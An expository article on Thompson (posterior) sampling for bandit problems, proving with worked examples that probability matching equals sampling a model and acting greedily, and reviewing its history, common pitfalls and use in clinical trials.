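# Posterior sampling as a randomised decision rule: why matching the probability of optimality equals sampling a model and acting greedily

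## What choice problem does posterior sampling address?

Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, is a rule for making the same kind of choice repeatedly without knowing beforehand how good each option is. William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for assigning patients to treatments, and internet companies now use it to pick advertisements and recommendations. The rule has two standard descriptions. In the first, an agent takes each action with a probability equal to the probability that the action is best, given everything observed so far. In the second, the agent samples one hypothesis about the world from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The two descriptions call for different computations but produce the same behaviour, and much of the theory of posterior sampling relies on switching between them.

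### The bandit problem

Posterior sampling addresses the multi-armed bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2018) retells the story of a gambler playing a machine with several arms. Each arm pays out at random from a distribution the gambler doesn't know. The gambler can learn about an arm only by pulling it, and trying another arm to learn about it means giving up a pull of the one that looks best so far.

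An agent (a person or a program) chooses an action A_t in each round t and receives a reward R_t. An unknown parameter θ determines the mean reward f_θ(a) of every action a, and R_t is the chosen action's mean reward plus noise. In the simplest version, the Bernoulli bandit, each reward is a success (1) or a failure (0), and θ lists each action's success probability.

The agent sees only the reward of the action it took. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment never finds out how that patient would have done on the other. Feedback on one action can still give information about others if θ links them. For example, a commuter who drives one route to work learns something about every route that shares a road with it. The plain Bernoulli bandit has no such link, so the agent stays as uncertain about an untried action as it was at the start.

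### Beliefs, greed and regret

An agent must choose between two treatments for the same illness, each with an unknown success probability. The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the pair of success probabilities θ. In this example, the two probabilities are independent under the prior, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The first patient receives the first treatment and recovers. The history H_t records all actions and observations before round t, so H_2 contains only the first treatment and its success. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the history to give the posterior, the agent's updated distribution over θ.

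This updating is simple when outcomes are successes or failures. The uniform distribution is the beta distribution Beta(1,1). Each success adds one to the first number for the action that produced it, and each failure adds one to the second. The numbers for the other actions don't change. After one success with the first treatment, its posterior is Beta(2,1), and the second treatment's is still Beta(1,1). The mean of Beta(a,b) is a/(a+b), so the expected success rates are 2/3 and 1/2.

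The greedy action is the one with the highest mean reward under a given model. Here, if the model is the posterior average, that is the first treatment. Sperger, Laber and Kosorok warn in *Thompson Sampling for mHealth and Precision Health Applications* that an agent that always takes the greedy action in a trial can get stuck on the inferior treatment by chance. Suppose the true success probabilities are 0.6 for the first treatment and 0.9 for the second, and the agent breaks ties in favour of the first. It will stay with the first treatment until failures there outnumber successes. Because it starts one success ahead, it switches only if later failures at some point exceed later successes by two. The chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)², or 4/9, so the agent has a 5/9 chance of never trying the better treatment.

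Regret measures this kind of loss. Write A* for the optimal action, the one with the highest mean reward under the true θ, with some fixed rule for breaking ties. The regret over T rounds is

Regret(T, θ) = Σ_{t=1..T} E[ f_θ(A*) − f_θ(A_t) | θ ].

If two treatments succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, an agent that keeps choosing the worse one loses an average of 30 recoveries per hundred patients.

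Regret depends on the true θ, which the agent does not know, so Bayesian regret averages it over the prior. If both success probabilities come from the uniform distribution, the larger of the two averages 2/3, while a treatment picked by a fair coin averages 1/2. A doctor who flips that coin for every patient has a Bayesian regret of 1/6 per patient, or about 17 lost recoveries per hundred patients. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, prefer this measure because it makes sense for any prior and any way of linking the actions. However, Bayesian regret can be low even when losses are heavy at values of θ that are rare under the prior.

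A randomised decision rule maps each history to a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent draws its action. The greedy rule is the extreme case that puts all the probability on one action. The coin-flipping doctor's rule is also randomised, but it gives the same distribution whatever the history. Posterior sampling lies between these two because it randomises with probabilities that depend on the history.

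### Two descriptions of the rule

The agent does not know θ, so it does not know the optimal action A* either. Its posterior on θ gives each action a probability of being optimal, α_t(a) = P(A* = a | H_t), which we call the optimal-action probability.

The action-level description of posterior sampling is: compute α_t, then choose action a with probability α_t(a).

At the level of models, posterior sampling draws one parameter θ̂_t from the posterior on θ, then takes the action that maximises f_θ̂_t(a), which is the greedy action for the drawn model.

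The rule is also called probability matching because, in the first of these recipes, the probability of choosing an action matches the probability that it is optimal. Psychologists and statisticians also use that phrase for something posterior sampling does not do, which is predicting outcomes in proportion to how often they occur (guessing "rain" on 60% of days because it rains on 60% of days).

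For the two treatments, the action-level recipe needs the probability that the first treatment is better. The density of Beta(2,1) at x is 2x, and a uniform rival falls below x with probability x, so

P(θ₁ > θ₂ | H_t) = ∫₀¹ 2x · x dx = 2/3.

The agent could roll a die and give the first treatment on any number from one to four. Under the model-level recipe, it would instead draw a success probability for each treatment and choose the treatment with the higher draw. If the draws are 0.74 and 0.58, for example, the next patient gets the first treatment. The first treatment's draw has the Beta(2,1) distribution, so the agent can produce it by taking the larger of two independent uniform numbers. The second treatment's draw is a third uniform number, and that treatment is chosen only when its number is the largest of the three, which happens one time in three. The model-level recipe therefore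 picks the first treatment two times in three, as the die does. A short proof shows that the two methods agree for any posterior and any set of actions.

The first treatment's expected success rate and its probability of being better are both 2/3, but only because its rival's success rate is uniformly distributed. In general the two quantities differ. Russo and colleagues give an example with three actions, again with uniform priors. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in one of three. The second and third both have an expected success rate of about 0.4. But the second is almost certainly worse than the first, whereas the third, with only three tries, has about an 18% chance of exceeding 0.6. Posterior sampling therefore takes the third action in about 18% of rounds and practically never takes the second. A greedy agent would take neither.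 A common modification of the greedy rule takes a uniformly random action in a small fraction of rounds, so it would try the second as often as the third.

Russo and colleagues also correct a common misreading, in which the agent draws a plausible outcome for each action instead of a plausible success probability. In the two-treatment case, a drawn outcome would be a success with probability 2/3 for the first treatment and 1/2 for the second. The first would win outright with probability 1/3 and tie with probability 1/2, so with fair tie-breaking the agent would choose it with probability 7/12, rather than the 2/3 that posterior sampling gives.

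The odds then move with each result. From Beta(2,1) against Beta(1,1), the next patient can bring four outcomes:

| Treatment given | Result | New posteriors | Probability that the first is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Success | Beta(3,1) and Beta(1,1) | 3/4 |
| First | Failure | Beta(2,2) and Beta(1,1) | 1/2 |
| Second | Success | Beta(2,1) and Beta(2,1) | 1/2 |
| Second | Failure | Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2) | 5/6 |

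For the next patient alone, the greedy choice is better than posterior sampling. Given the one recorded success, the better treatment has an expected success rate of 3/4. The first treatment's expected rate is 1/12 below this, and the second's is 1/4 below. Posterior sampling chooses between them at random, with an average shortfall of 5/36, compared with 3/36 for the greedy choice. However, trying the second treatment gives information about it, and whether that is worth the extra loss depends on how many patients are still to come.

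The uniform prior simplifies the arithmetic but is hard to defend for real treatments. Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, object that it makes a response rate of 95% as likely as one of 50%. They also object that it gives the difference between two treatments a standard deviation of about 0.41, when drugs that reach late-stage trials typically differ from their comparators by a few percentage points. With a more cautious prior of Beta(10,10) for both treatments, the same single success raises the probability that the first is better from 1/2 to only about 0.56, and posterior sampling would choose the first treatment with that probability.

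### How the two descriptions entered the literature

The action-level description came first. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, considered patients who must receive one of two treatments, each ending in success or failure, with uniform priors on the unknown success rates. He wanted the share of patients on a treatment to rise steadily with the probability P that it is the better one. He argued against the practice of making no distinction between the treatments up to some point and then rejecting one entirely. Two years later he restated the proposal and said that, to his knowledge, nobody else had yet published on the problem.

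That leaves open which increasing function f(P) to use. Thompson chose the one that makes two risks equal. The chance of assigning a patient to the first treatment when it is not the better one is (1 − P) · f(P), and the corresponding chance for the second treatment is P · (1 − f(P)). These are equal only when f(P) = P, which makes the total risk of a wrong assignment 2P(1 − P).

This justification is rather thin. With P = 2/3 the total risk is 4/9, while giving everyone the first treatment has a risk of 1/3. Equal risks balance the two errors, but the derivation leaves out what the doctor could learn from a result about later patients. The modern case for the rule, which came much later, is based on learning.

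For decades few people took up the proposal, though several rediscovered it independently. Wyatt did so in a 1997 doctoral thesis, again in the action-level form. The model-level form was in print soon afterwards, in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000). That paper dealt with Markov decision processes, in which an action also affects the state from which the next choice starts. The probability that a whole course of action is optimal is awkward to compute in these problems. Strens proposed drawing one hypothetical process from the posterior, solving it, and following the solution for a while before drawing again.

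Strens's introduction explains posterior sampling with a two-armed bandit. The agent takes "a sample of size 1 from the posterior distribution" of the two expected rewards, chooses the action with the larger value, updates the posterior, and draws again before the next choice. This is a complete model-level description of the rule, so it is not quite right to credit Strens only with the version for Markov decision processes and date the bandit version to 2010, as is sometimes done. It is harder to establish whether anyone described the rule before Strens.

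Scott's contribution in *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit* (2010) was to put the two descriptions side by side. Writing at Google with website experiments in mind, Scott defined the rule by the optimality probabilities and called it "randomized probability matching". In a short passage headed "Implicit allocation", Scott then observed that these probabilities usually don't need to be computed, because drawing once from the posterior and choosing the best action under that draw selects each action with the right probability. A year later, Chapelle and Li did the same in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*. They wrote the probability of choosing an action as an integral over the posterior and noted that the agent can make one random draw instead of computing the integral.

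Russo and colleagues credit these two articles with much of the revival that followed, mainly because of their experiments. Chapelle and Li compared posterior sampling with upper confidence bound methods, which assign each action a value that its mean reward is unlikely to exceed and take the action with the highest value. In one simulation with ten items and a million rounds, posterior sampling had an average regret of 9,105, against 24,145 for the confidence-bound method. When feedback arrived only every 1,000 rounds, the figures were 59,256 and 226,220. Chapelle and Li attributed the widening gap to randomisation, since a deterministic rule repeats the same choice until new data arrive. The margin was much narrower on an advertising task, where regret in click-through rate was 3.81% for posterior sampling, 4.14% for the best-tuned confidence-bound method and 5.00% for the greedy rule.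 The advertisements and page visits in that test were real, but the clicks were simulated and the posterior was approximate.

These results had little theory behind them, and Chapelle and Li suspected that this was why the method had stayed unpopular. Lai and Robbins had shown that the regret of any sensible bandit rule must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, with a constant that depends on the problem. A year after Chapelle and Li's paper, Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that posterior sampling attains this rate for Bernoulli rewards, settling a question that they describe as open since 1933. Russo and Van Roy followed with bounds on Bayesian regret that allow arbitrary priors and linked actions. They introduce the rule in its action-level form and treat "posterior sampling", "Thompson sampling" and "probability matching"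 as three names for one algorithm. This usage is safe only if drawing a model and matching the probabilities are always equivalent.

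## Why do the two descriptions define the same rule?

The two descriptions agree because the optimal action is a function of the model. The model θ determines the mean reward of every action and, with a fixed rule for ties, a single optimal action a*(θ). The unknown optimal action A* is therefore a*(θ), and an agent that draws a model θ̂_t takes the action a*(θ̂_t). Given the history, θ and θ̂_t have the same distribution because the agent draws θ̂_t from the posterior, so a*(θ) and a*(θ̂_t) also have the same distribution.

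### The proof

Suppose an agent has three actions, and its posterior has narrowed θ down to four models:

| Model | Posterior probability | Mean reward of action 1 | Mean reward of action 2 | Mean reward of action 3 | Optimal action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 |

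Action 2 is optimal in models 2 and 3, so the probability that it is optimal is 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. An agent using the action-level recipe computes this probability and takes action 2 with that probability. An agent using the model-level recipe takes action 2 when it draws model 2 or model 3, which also has probability 0.45. The two recipes also give the same probabilities for action 1 (0.40) and action 3 (0.15). Model 1 is the most probable model, but action 2 is the action most likely to be optimal, because models 2 and 3 together are more probable than model 1.

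With infinitely many models, posterior mass takes the place of these sums. Let B be any set of actions. Then

P(A_t ∈ B | H_t) = P(a*(θ̂_t) ∈ B | H_t) = P(a*(θ) ∈ B | H_t) = α_t(B).

The first equality describes how the agent acts. The second holds because the drawn parameter and the true one have the same distribution given H_t, so they are equally likely to fall in the set of parameters whose optimal action lies in B. The last equality is the definition of α_t. Probability theorists call α_t the pushforward of the posterior under a*. It gives each action the total posterior probability of the parameters for which that action is optimal.

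Rosenberg's lecture notes, *Thompson Sampling for Bandits*, give this argument in one line and call the two-step draw the "Thompson sampling trick". *Asymptotic Convergence of Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2020) divides the parameter set into regions Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on, where Θ_i contains the parameters for which action i is optimal. Posterior sampling takes action i with probability equal to the posterior mass of Θ_i.

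The two recipes give the same distribution over actions after every history, so they also give the same distribution over whole sequences of actions and rewards. Their regret is therefore equal for every value of θ, not only on average over the prior. An observer who saw only the actions and rewards could not tell which recipe an agent was using.

The proof uses sets of actions because the probabilities of single actions do not always determine the rule. Suppose a doctor can choose any dose between 0 and 1, and the mean reward falls with the squared distance from an unknown best dose θ. Then a*(θ) = θ, and under a continuous posterior each dose has probability zero of being optimal, so "take each action with the probability that it is optimal" does not specify how to choose a dose. The doctor can still match the probability that the best dose lies in any given interval, such as 0.3 to 0.4,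 by drawing θ̂_t from the posterior and giving that dose. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) accordingly introduces the rule in terms of optimality probabilities but defines the algorithm as a parameter draw followed by the optimal-action function.

The unknown quantity can also be a table of the outcomes that every action would produce in every round, instead of a parameter, as in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024). The agent has seen some of the entries. It fills in the rest with a random draw from their distribution given what it has seen, then takes the action with the highest average reward in the completed table. The paper points out that applying any function to an exact posterior sample gives an exact posterior sample of that function's value. The optimal action is a function of the table,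 so the same proof applies. A follow-up, *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), extends the method to decisions in which the agent first sees some context, such as a patient's age, and notes that one sample per decision is enough.

Carrying the posterior through a* loses information, because several models can share an optimal action. This matters when the available actions change from round to round, as Russo and Van Roy allow. The agent then takes the best available action under the model it draws. Suppose action 2 becomes unavailable in the example above. Action 3 is better than action 1 in models 2, 3 and 4, so the agent should now take action 3 with probability 0.60 and action 1 with probability 0.40. An agent that had kept only the old probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15 might drop action 2 and rescale the other two, which would make it take action 1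 with probability 0.73 instead of 0.40. To avoid this mistake, an agent using the action-level recipe has to recompute the probabilities from the posterior, while the model-level recipe needs no extra step.

### What the proof requires

Both descriptions assume that a best action exists. One always does when there are finitely many actions, but may not when there are infinitely many. For example, if action n has a mean reward of 1 − 1/n, every action is worse than the next. Russo and Van Roy assume that a maximum exists with probability one and mention that their results can do without this assumption. One fix is to replace a*(θ) with the lowest-numbered action whose mean reward is within, say, 0.01 of the supremum. The proof works for any function of θ, so sampling a model and taking this action still chooses each action with the posterior probability that it is the lowest-numbered action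 within 0.01 of the supremum.

The function a* also has to be measurable, meaning the posterior assigns a probability to the set of parameters whose optimal action lies in B. Russo and Van Roy set this technicality aside. Measurability is easy to check for a finite or countable list of actions, since Θ_i contains the parameters that satisfy a list of comparisons between action i and each other action. For a continuum of actions, it is enough that the action set is compact (closed and bounded, for doses on a line) and the mean reward is continuous in the action.

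When arms can tie, their probabilities of being optimal can add up to more than 1. Suppose there are two arms and three equally likely models. Arm 1 is better in the first model, arm 2 is better in the second, and the arms are equally good in the third. Each arm is optimal in two of the three models, so each has a 2/3 probability of being optimal. These probabilities add up to 4/3, so no agent can choose its actions with them. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) explains that optimality does not divide the models into separate groups here, because the tied model belongs to both arms.

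A tie rule decides which action counts as optimal in the tied model. Kalkanlı and Özgür choose the lowest-numbered action, which makes the optimal-action probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Guo and colleagues suggest choosing among the tied actions at random, which makes them 1/2 and 1/2. Either rule works as long as both recipes use the same one. An agent that computes the probabilities with the first rule but breaks ties in its draws with the second will take arm 1 half the time instead of two-thirds of the time. Under the random rule, A* is no longer a function of θ alone, so its definition has to include a separate coin flip. In their simulations, Russo and colleagues compromise by ranking the actions at random at the start of each run and breaking ties by that ranking, so that no action has an advantage across runs.

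Rescaling the probabilities that add up to 4/3 so that they sum to 1 does not, in general, give the same rule as drawing a model and acting greedily. In this example it gives 1/2 each, the same as tossing a coin, but only because the arms are symmetric. Suppose instead that there are three arms and two equally likely models. Arm 1 is the sole best in one model, and arms 2 and 3 tie for best in the other. Each arm has probability 1/2 of being optimal, so rescaling gives each of them 1/3. But an agent that draws a model takes arm 1 half the time, whatever its tie rule.

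In the Beta example from the previous section, an exact tie has probability zero, as it does in most models with a continuous posterior. Ties matter mainly when the agent considers only a few models. Even then, the tie rule does not affect the agent's expected reward in the current round, though it can affect what the agent learns.

Finally, the draw needs fresh randomness. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, represent this with a sequence of random variables, one per round, independent of one another, all the outcomes and the unknown truth. An action may depend only on the history and that round's variable.

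Suppose a doctor starts with uniform priors on the success rates of two treatments and draws one random number U, uniformly between 0 and 1, to use for every patient. The doctor gives the first treatment whenever U is below the current probability that this treatment is better. That probability starts at 1/2, so if the first patient gets the first treatment, U must be below 1/2. If that patient recovers, the probability rises to 2/3. Posterior sampling would then give the next patient the first treatment with probability 2/3, but this doctor is certain to give it because U is still below 1/2. The doctor compares U with the correct probability each time, but given the history, U is no longer uniform between 0 and 1.

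### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The two descriptions agree in the four-model example whether or not its posterior probabilities are right. Let q be any distribution over models. An agent can draw a model from q and take the action that is best in it. Or it can calculate each action's probability of being optimal under q, then draw an action with those probabilities. The two procedures produce the same distribution over actions for every q, and this equivalence is the procedural identity. For example, if q gives each of the four models a weight of 1/4, both procedures take action 2 half the time and each of the other actions a quarter of the time.

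A separate claim is that A_t has the same distribution as the true optimal action A* given H_t. This holds only if q is the correct posterior, meaning that θ is drawn from the prior, rewards follow the assumed model, and the agent applies Bayes' rule without error. If the posterior in the table is correct, action 2 is optimal with probability 0.45, but an agent that weights the models equally takes it with probability 0.50 under both descriptions. Regret proofs for posterior sampling rely on this separate claim, so the equivalence of the two descriptions isn't enough for them.

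Even with the correct posterior, A_t and A* have the same distribution only for someone whose information is H_t, which is what the agent knows. Suppose the first of two treatments is better, and a colleague of the doctor knows this. For the colleague, A* is the first treatment with probability 1, but the doctor still administers it with probability 2/3.

Having the same distribution also does not mean being the same action. Russo and Van Roy note that, given the history, the agent's action depends only on its fresh randomness, and is therefore independent of A*. The two coincide on action a with probability α_t(a)², so

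P(A_t = A* | H_t) = Σ_a α_t(a)².

When the two actions have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 of being optimal, the rule picks the optimal action with probability 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. The other 4/9 is the risk of a wrong assignment in Thompson's 1933 derivation.

A_t and A* match with probability 5/9 only if they are independent. If an oracle chose the treatment, A_t would always equal A*, and the two would still have the same distribution. Two random choices that each pick the first treatment with probability 2/3 can also match as little as one-third of the time.

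The chance of coinciding tends to grow as the agent learns. In the two-treatment example, it averages 16/27, or 0.59, after one more patient, up from 0.56. Kalkanlı and Özgür prove that if there are at most countably many actions and the average Bayesian regret per round goes to zero, the probability that posterior sampling takes the optimal action converges to 1. Their proof uses the second claim. Since each choice probability is the posterior probability of a fixed event, its expected value after the next observation equals its current value. For example, if the next patient gets the first treatment, the probability that this treatment is better goes from 2/3 to either 3/4 (after a success) or 1/2 (after a failure), and its expected value is 2/3 · 3/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 2/3.

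Low regret alone does not guarantee convergence. Kalkanlı and Özgür describe a rule that takes one fixed action in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and otherwise follows an algorithm whose regret grows like √T. The combined rule's regret also grows like √T because the fixed-action rounds become increasingly rare, but the rule never stops returning to that action, even if it is a bad one.

### Drawing each action's mean separately

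Some procedures resemble posterior sampling but apply a* to draws from the wrong distribution. A common one draws each action's mean reward separately, from its marginal posterior. This is correct if the means are independent under the posterior, as they are for the two treatments. If they are correlated, the agent has to draw them together. In the four-model example, separate draws could combine a mean of 0.7 for action 1 with a mean of 0.9 for action 3, a pair that no model contains.

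The effect is easy to calculate for two actions whose mean rewards θ₁ and θ₂ have a joint Gaussian posterior. Let their posterior means be μ₁ and μ₂, their standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and their correlation ρ. Action 1 is better when θ₁ − θ₂ is positive. This difference is also Gaussian, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂. Therefore

P(θ₁ > θ₂ | H_t) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) ),

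where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With posterior means of 1 and 0.5 and variances of 1, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the difference | Probability that action 1 is better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.9 | 1.95 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.9998 |

The marginal distributions are the same in every row, so an agent that draws from them separately takes action 1 with probability 0.64 in each. This matches the probability that action 1 is optimal only when the correlation is zero.

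A commuter is choosing between two routes that share most of their length. Nearly all of the commuter's uncertainty is about traffic on the shared road, which would delay both routes equally and so doesn't affect which is faster. A joint draw uses the same traffic on the shared road for both routes. Separate draws can have the road jammed for one route and clear for the other, so uncertainty about it affects the choice. With a correlation of 0.9, separate draws send the commuter down the apparently worse route 36% of the time, compared with 13% for joint draws. Since the expected rewards differ by 0.5, this lowers the average reward by a further 0.115 per round. With a negative correlation, separate draws explore slightly too little.

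Russo and Van Roy write out the Gaussian case for independent arms and for a linear model. With independent arms, the covariance matrix is diagonal, so drawing the whole vector of means is the same as drawing each mean separately. In the linear model, each action has a known list of features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights θ. The agent draws one vector of weights from a Gaussian with the full covariance matrix and uses it to evaluate every action. Actions with similar features then get similar mean rewards within each draw, so the draw already accounts for the correlations between actions.

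### Drawing rewards instead of mean rewards

An agent can also go wrong by drawing a reward for each action instead of a mean reward. In the previous section, this mistake gave the first treatment a probability of 7/12 instead of 2/3. The proof above helps explain the 7/12. An agent that draws an outcome for each treatment and picks the better one is still applying a function to a random draw, so it still matches a probability, in this case the probability that the first treatment would do better on the next patient, with ties decided by a coin flip. Posterior sampling instead matches the probability that the first treatment has the higher success rate, which is 2/3.

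More data do not fix this, because they reduce uncertainty about the success rates but not the randomness of individual outcomes. Suppose the agent has learned that the success rates are exactly 0.6 and 0.9. Posterior sampling now always gives the better treatment. If the agent compares simulated outcomes instead, the better treatment wins with probability 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.36 and ties with probability 0.58. With ties split evenly, the agent gives it only 65% of the time. The other 35% of patients get the worse treatment, which means about ten fewer recoveries per hundred patients for as long as the agent keeps going.

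An agent that draws rewards instead of mean rewards can also explore too little. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes a bandit with K actions, all but one of which are known to give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The last action gives either always 1 or always 0, and the agent considers both equally likely. Trying it once would reveal which. However, every action's next reward has the same distribution, so an agent that draws rewards picks the last action with probability only 1/K. An agent that draws mean rewards gets 1/2 for each ordinary action and either 0 or 1 for the last one. It therefore picks the last action with probability 1/2, which is also the probability that this action is optimal. With 100 actions, it takes 2 rounds on average to first try the last action, while the agent that draws rewards takes 100. *Approximate Thompson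 Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) compares regret in the same example. Regret stays below a constant for exact posterior sampling, however many actions there are, but grows in proportion to their number for an agent that relies only on predictions of single rewards.

An agent that can only simulate outcomes, and has no explicit distribution over mean rewards, can still approximate posterior sampling by simulating many outcomes for each action. The algorithm that Wen and colleagues propose simulates τ outcomes per action, draws mean rewards that are plausible given those outcomes, and acts greedily on them. It becomes exact posterior sampling if the simulations follow the correct predictive distribution and τ goes to infinity. Their regret bound allows for a loss of up to K/√(2τ) per round from using a finite τ. This guarantee is weak, since with ten actions, reducing this term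 to 0.1 takes 5,000 simulated outcomes per action.

Wen and colleagues also suggest a cheaper version, which just averages the simulated outcomes, though they leave its analysis to future work. For the two treatments, we can work out what it does. Suppose the agent simulates n patients per treatment. Under the uniform posterior, the second treatment's number of successes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n. If the first treatment has k successes, it therefore wins with probability (k + 1/2)/(n + 1), counting a tie as half a win. Under Beta(2,1), k averages 2n/3, so the agent gives the first treatment with probability

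(2n/3 + 1/2)/(n + 1) = (4n + 3)/(6(n + 1)).

This is 7/12 for n = 1 and approaches 2/3 as n grows.

However, all n simulated patients on a treatment have to share one success rate. The agent can ensure this by drawing a rate first, or by simulating the patients one after another and updating its beliefs after each simulated result. If it instead simulates every patient afresh from its current prediction (a success rate of 2/3 for the first treatment and 1/2 for the second), the outcome is quite different:

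| Simulated patients per treatment | Probability of giving the first treatment, shared success rate | Probability of giving the first treatment, separate predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 0.652 | 0.774 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.992 |
| No limit | 0.667 | 1 |

With separate predictions, the averages settle at 2/3 and 1/2, and the agent ends up following the greedy rule, which can keep choosing the worse treatment forever. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* reports experiments in which such agents, and agents that draw a single outcome per action, fail to explore properly.

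## How are the probabilities of optimality computed, and when are they needed?

An agent that draws a model and acts greedily on it takes each action a with probability exactly α_t(a), but it sees only the action chosen, not the value of α_t(a). That is enough if the agent only has to choose its next action. The probabilities themselves are needed if someone wants to alter them before acting, or to work out afterwards how likely a recorded choice was.

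### Calculating the probabilities

The calculation is simplest when the arms' mean rewards are independent under the posterior. Let g_i be the posterior density of arm i's mean reward, and G_j(x) the posterior probability that arm j's mean reward is below x. Arm i is optimal if its mean reward takes some value x and all the others fall below x. Integrating over x gives

α_t(i) = ∫ g_i(x) · ∏_{j≠i} G_j(x) dx.

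Suppose we add a third treatment, also untried, to the two from the earlier example. The posteriors are then Beta(2,1), Beta(1,1) and Beta(1,1). The first treatment's probability of being best is ∫₀¹ 2x · x · x dx = 1/2, and the other two have 1/4 each.

This integral is one-dimensional however many arms there are, as Russo (2018) points out in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*. Approximating it on a grid takes work proportional to the number of arms times the number of grid points. If the arms are correlated, the formula fails, because the probability that the other arms are below x then depends on arm i's own value.

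*Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* (Jeunen, 2025) derives exact expressions for two common cases. With independent Gaussian arms, the integral becomes the distribution function of a multivariate normal, which standard software can evaluate. With beta posteriors whose parameters are whole numbers, it becomes a finite sum. In one version, the number of terms is the product of the other arms' failure counts, so five arms with about 100 failures each need about 100 million terms. Evaluating the integral on a grid is much faster in that case.

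Monte Carlo estimation works for any posterior that the agent can sample from, whether or not the actions' values are correlated. The agent draws M models and records the share in which each action is best. If an action's true probability of being best is α, the standard error of its estimate is √(α(1 − α)/M). For α = 0.05, 10,000 draws give a standard error of 0.0022, or about 4% of the true probability. Halving that error takes four times as many draws. The relative error is larger for actions that are rarely best, and an action with α = 0.0001 has a 37% chance of not being best in any of the 10,000 draws.

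Estimating the probabilities this way is unnecessary if the agent then simply samples an action from the estimated probabilities. The estimates are right on average, so the agent takes each action with probability α_t(a) whether M is 1 or 10,000, and M = 1 is ordinary posterior sampling. The extra draws are useful only if the agent transforms the estimates before sampling, as in some clinical trials.

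### Clinical trials

Posterior sampling can swing heavily towards one treatment after a few early results. Thall and Wathen proposed a gentler rule in *Practical Bayesian adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* (2007). If p is the posterior probability that the first of two treatments is better, the next patient receives it with probability

p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c).

The rule raises the odds to the power c, so c = 1 gives posterior sampling and c = 0 gives a fair coin. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are odds of 4 to 1, which c = 1/2 turns into 2 to 1, or about 0.67 and 0.33. Thall and Wathen suggested either keeping c at 1/2 or letting it rise from near 0 to 1/2 over the trial. Halfway through, the rising version has c = 1/4 and turns the same 0.8 into 0.59. When c is between 0 and 1, a single posterior draw can't implement the rule, because it estimates p as either 1 or 0, and raising these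 to a power changes nothing.

Both authors later criticised such designs. In *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014) simulated trials of up to 200 patients in which the treatments had success probabilities of 0.25 and 0.35. The adaptive trials stopped early once the posterior probability that one treatment was better passed 0.99. One comparison design used the same stopping rule with equal allocation. Another checked the results only every 50 patients and used a decision rule that kept the false positive rate to 5%.

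| Allocation | Average surplus of patients on the better treatment | Chance of a surplus above 20 on the worse one | Chance of identifying the better treatment | False positives when the treatments are equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posterior sampling (c = 1) | 66 | 14% | 30% | 18% |
| c = 1/2 | 37 | 7% | 41% | 24% |
| c rising to 1/2 | 21 | 3% | 44% | 25% |
| Equal, checked continuously | 0 | 0% | 46% | 24% |
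| Equal, checked every 50 patients | 0 | 0% | 34% | 5% |

Posterior sampling helps patients on average but sometimes assigns many of them to the worse treatment. It also has less statistical power, so it is less likely to detect a real difference. Its lower false-positive rate explains part of the gap in the table, but not the result when the better treatment's success probability was 0.45. In that case, posterior sampling identified the better treatment in 59% of trials, compared with 86% for equal allocation checked every 50 patients, although both needed about 130 patients on average and the equal design had far fewer false positives.

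Uneven groups are one reason for the loss of power. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, a trial that splits 200 patients 180 to 20 measures the difference only as precisely as a trial of 72 patients split evenly.

Time trends cause a separate problem. Suppose treatments A and B are equally good, and both succeed in 20% of the first 100 patients and 40% of the next 100, perhaps because the later patients are less ill. If A looks better early on, the rule might give it to 50 of the first 100 patients and 80 of the next 100. A's expected success rate is then 32%, against 26% for B, purely because more of A's patients were treated later. When Thall and colleagues let both success probabilities rise by 0.20 over the trial, the false-positive rate doubled from 18% to 36% under posterior sampling. With c = 1/2 it rose from 24% to 32%. They concluded that adaptive randomisation "often introduces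 more problems than it solves" and recommended fixed randomisation for most trials whose main purpose is to compare treatments. They were more favourable to adaptive randomisation in early dose-finding trials, where some randomness stops a greedy rule from getting stuck on a poor dose.

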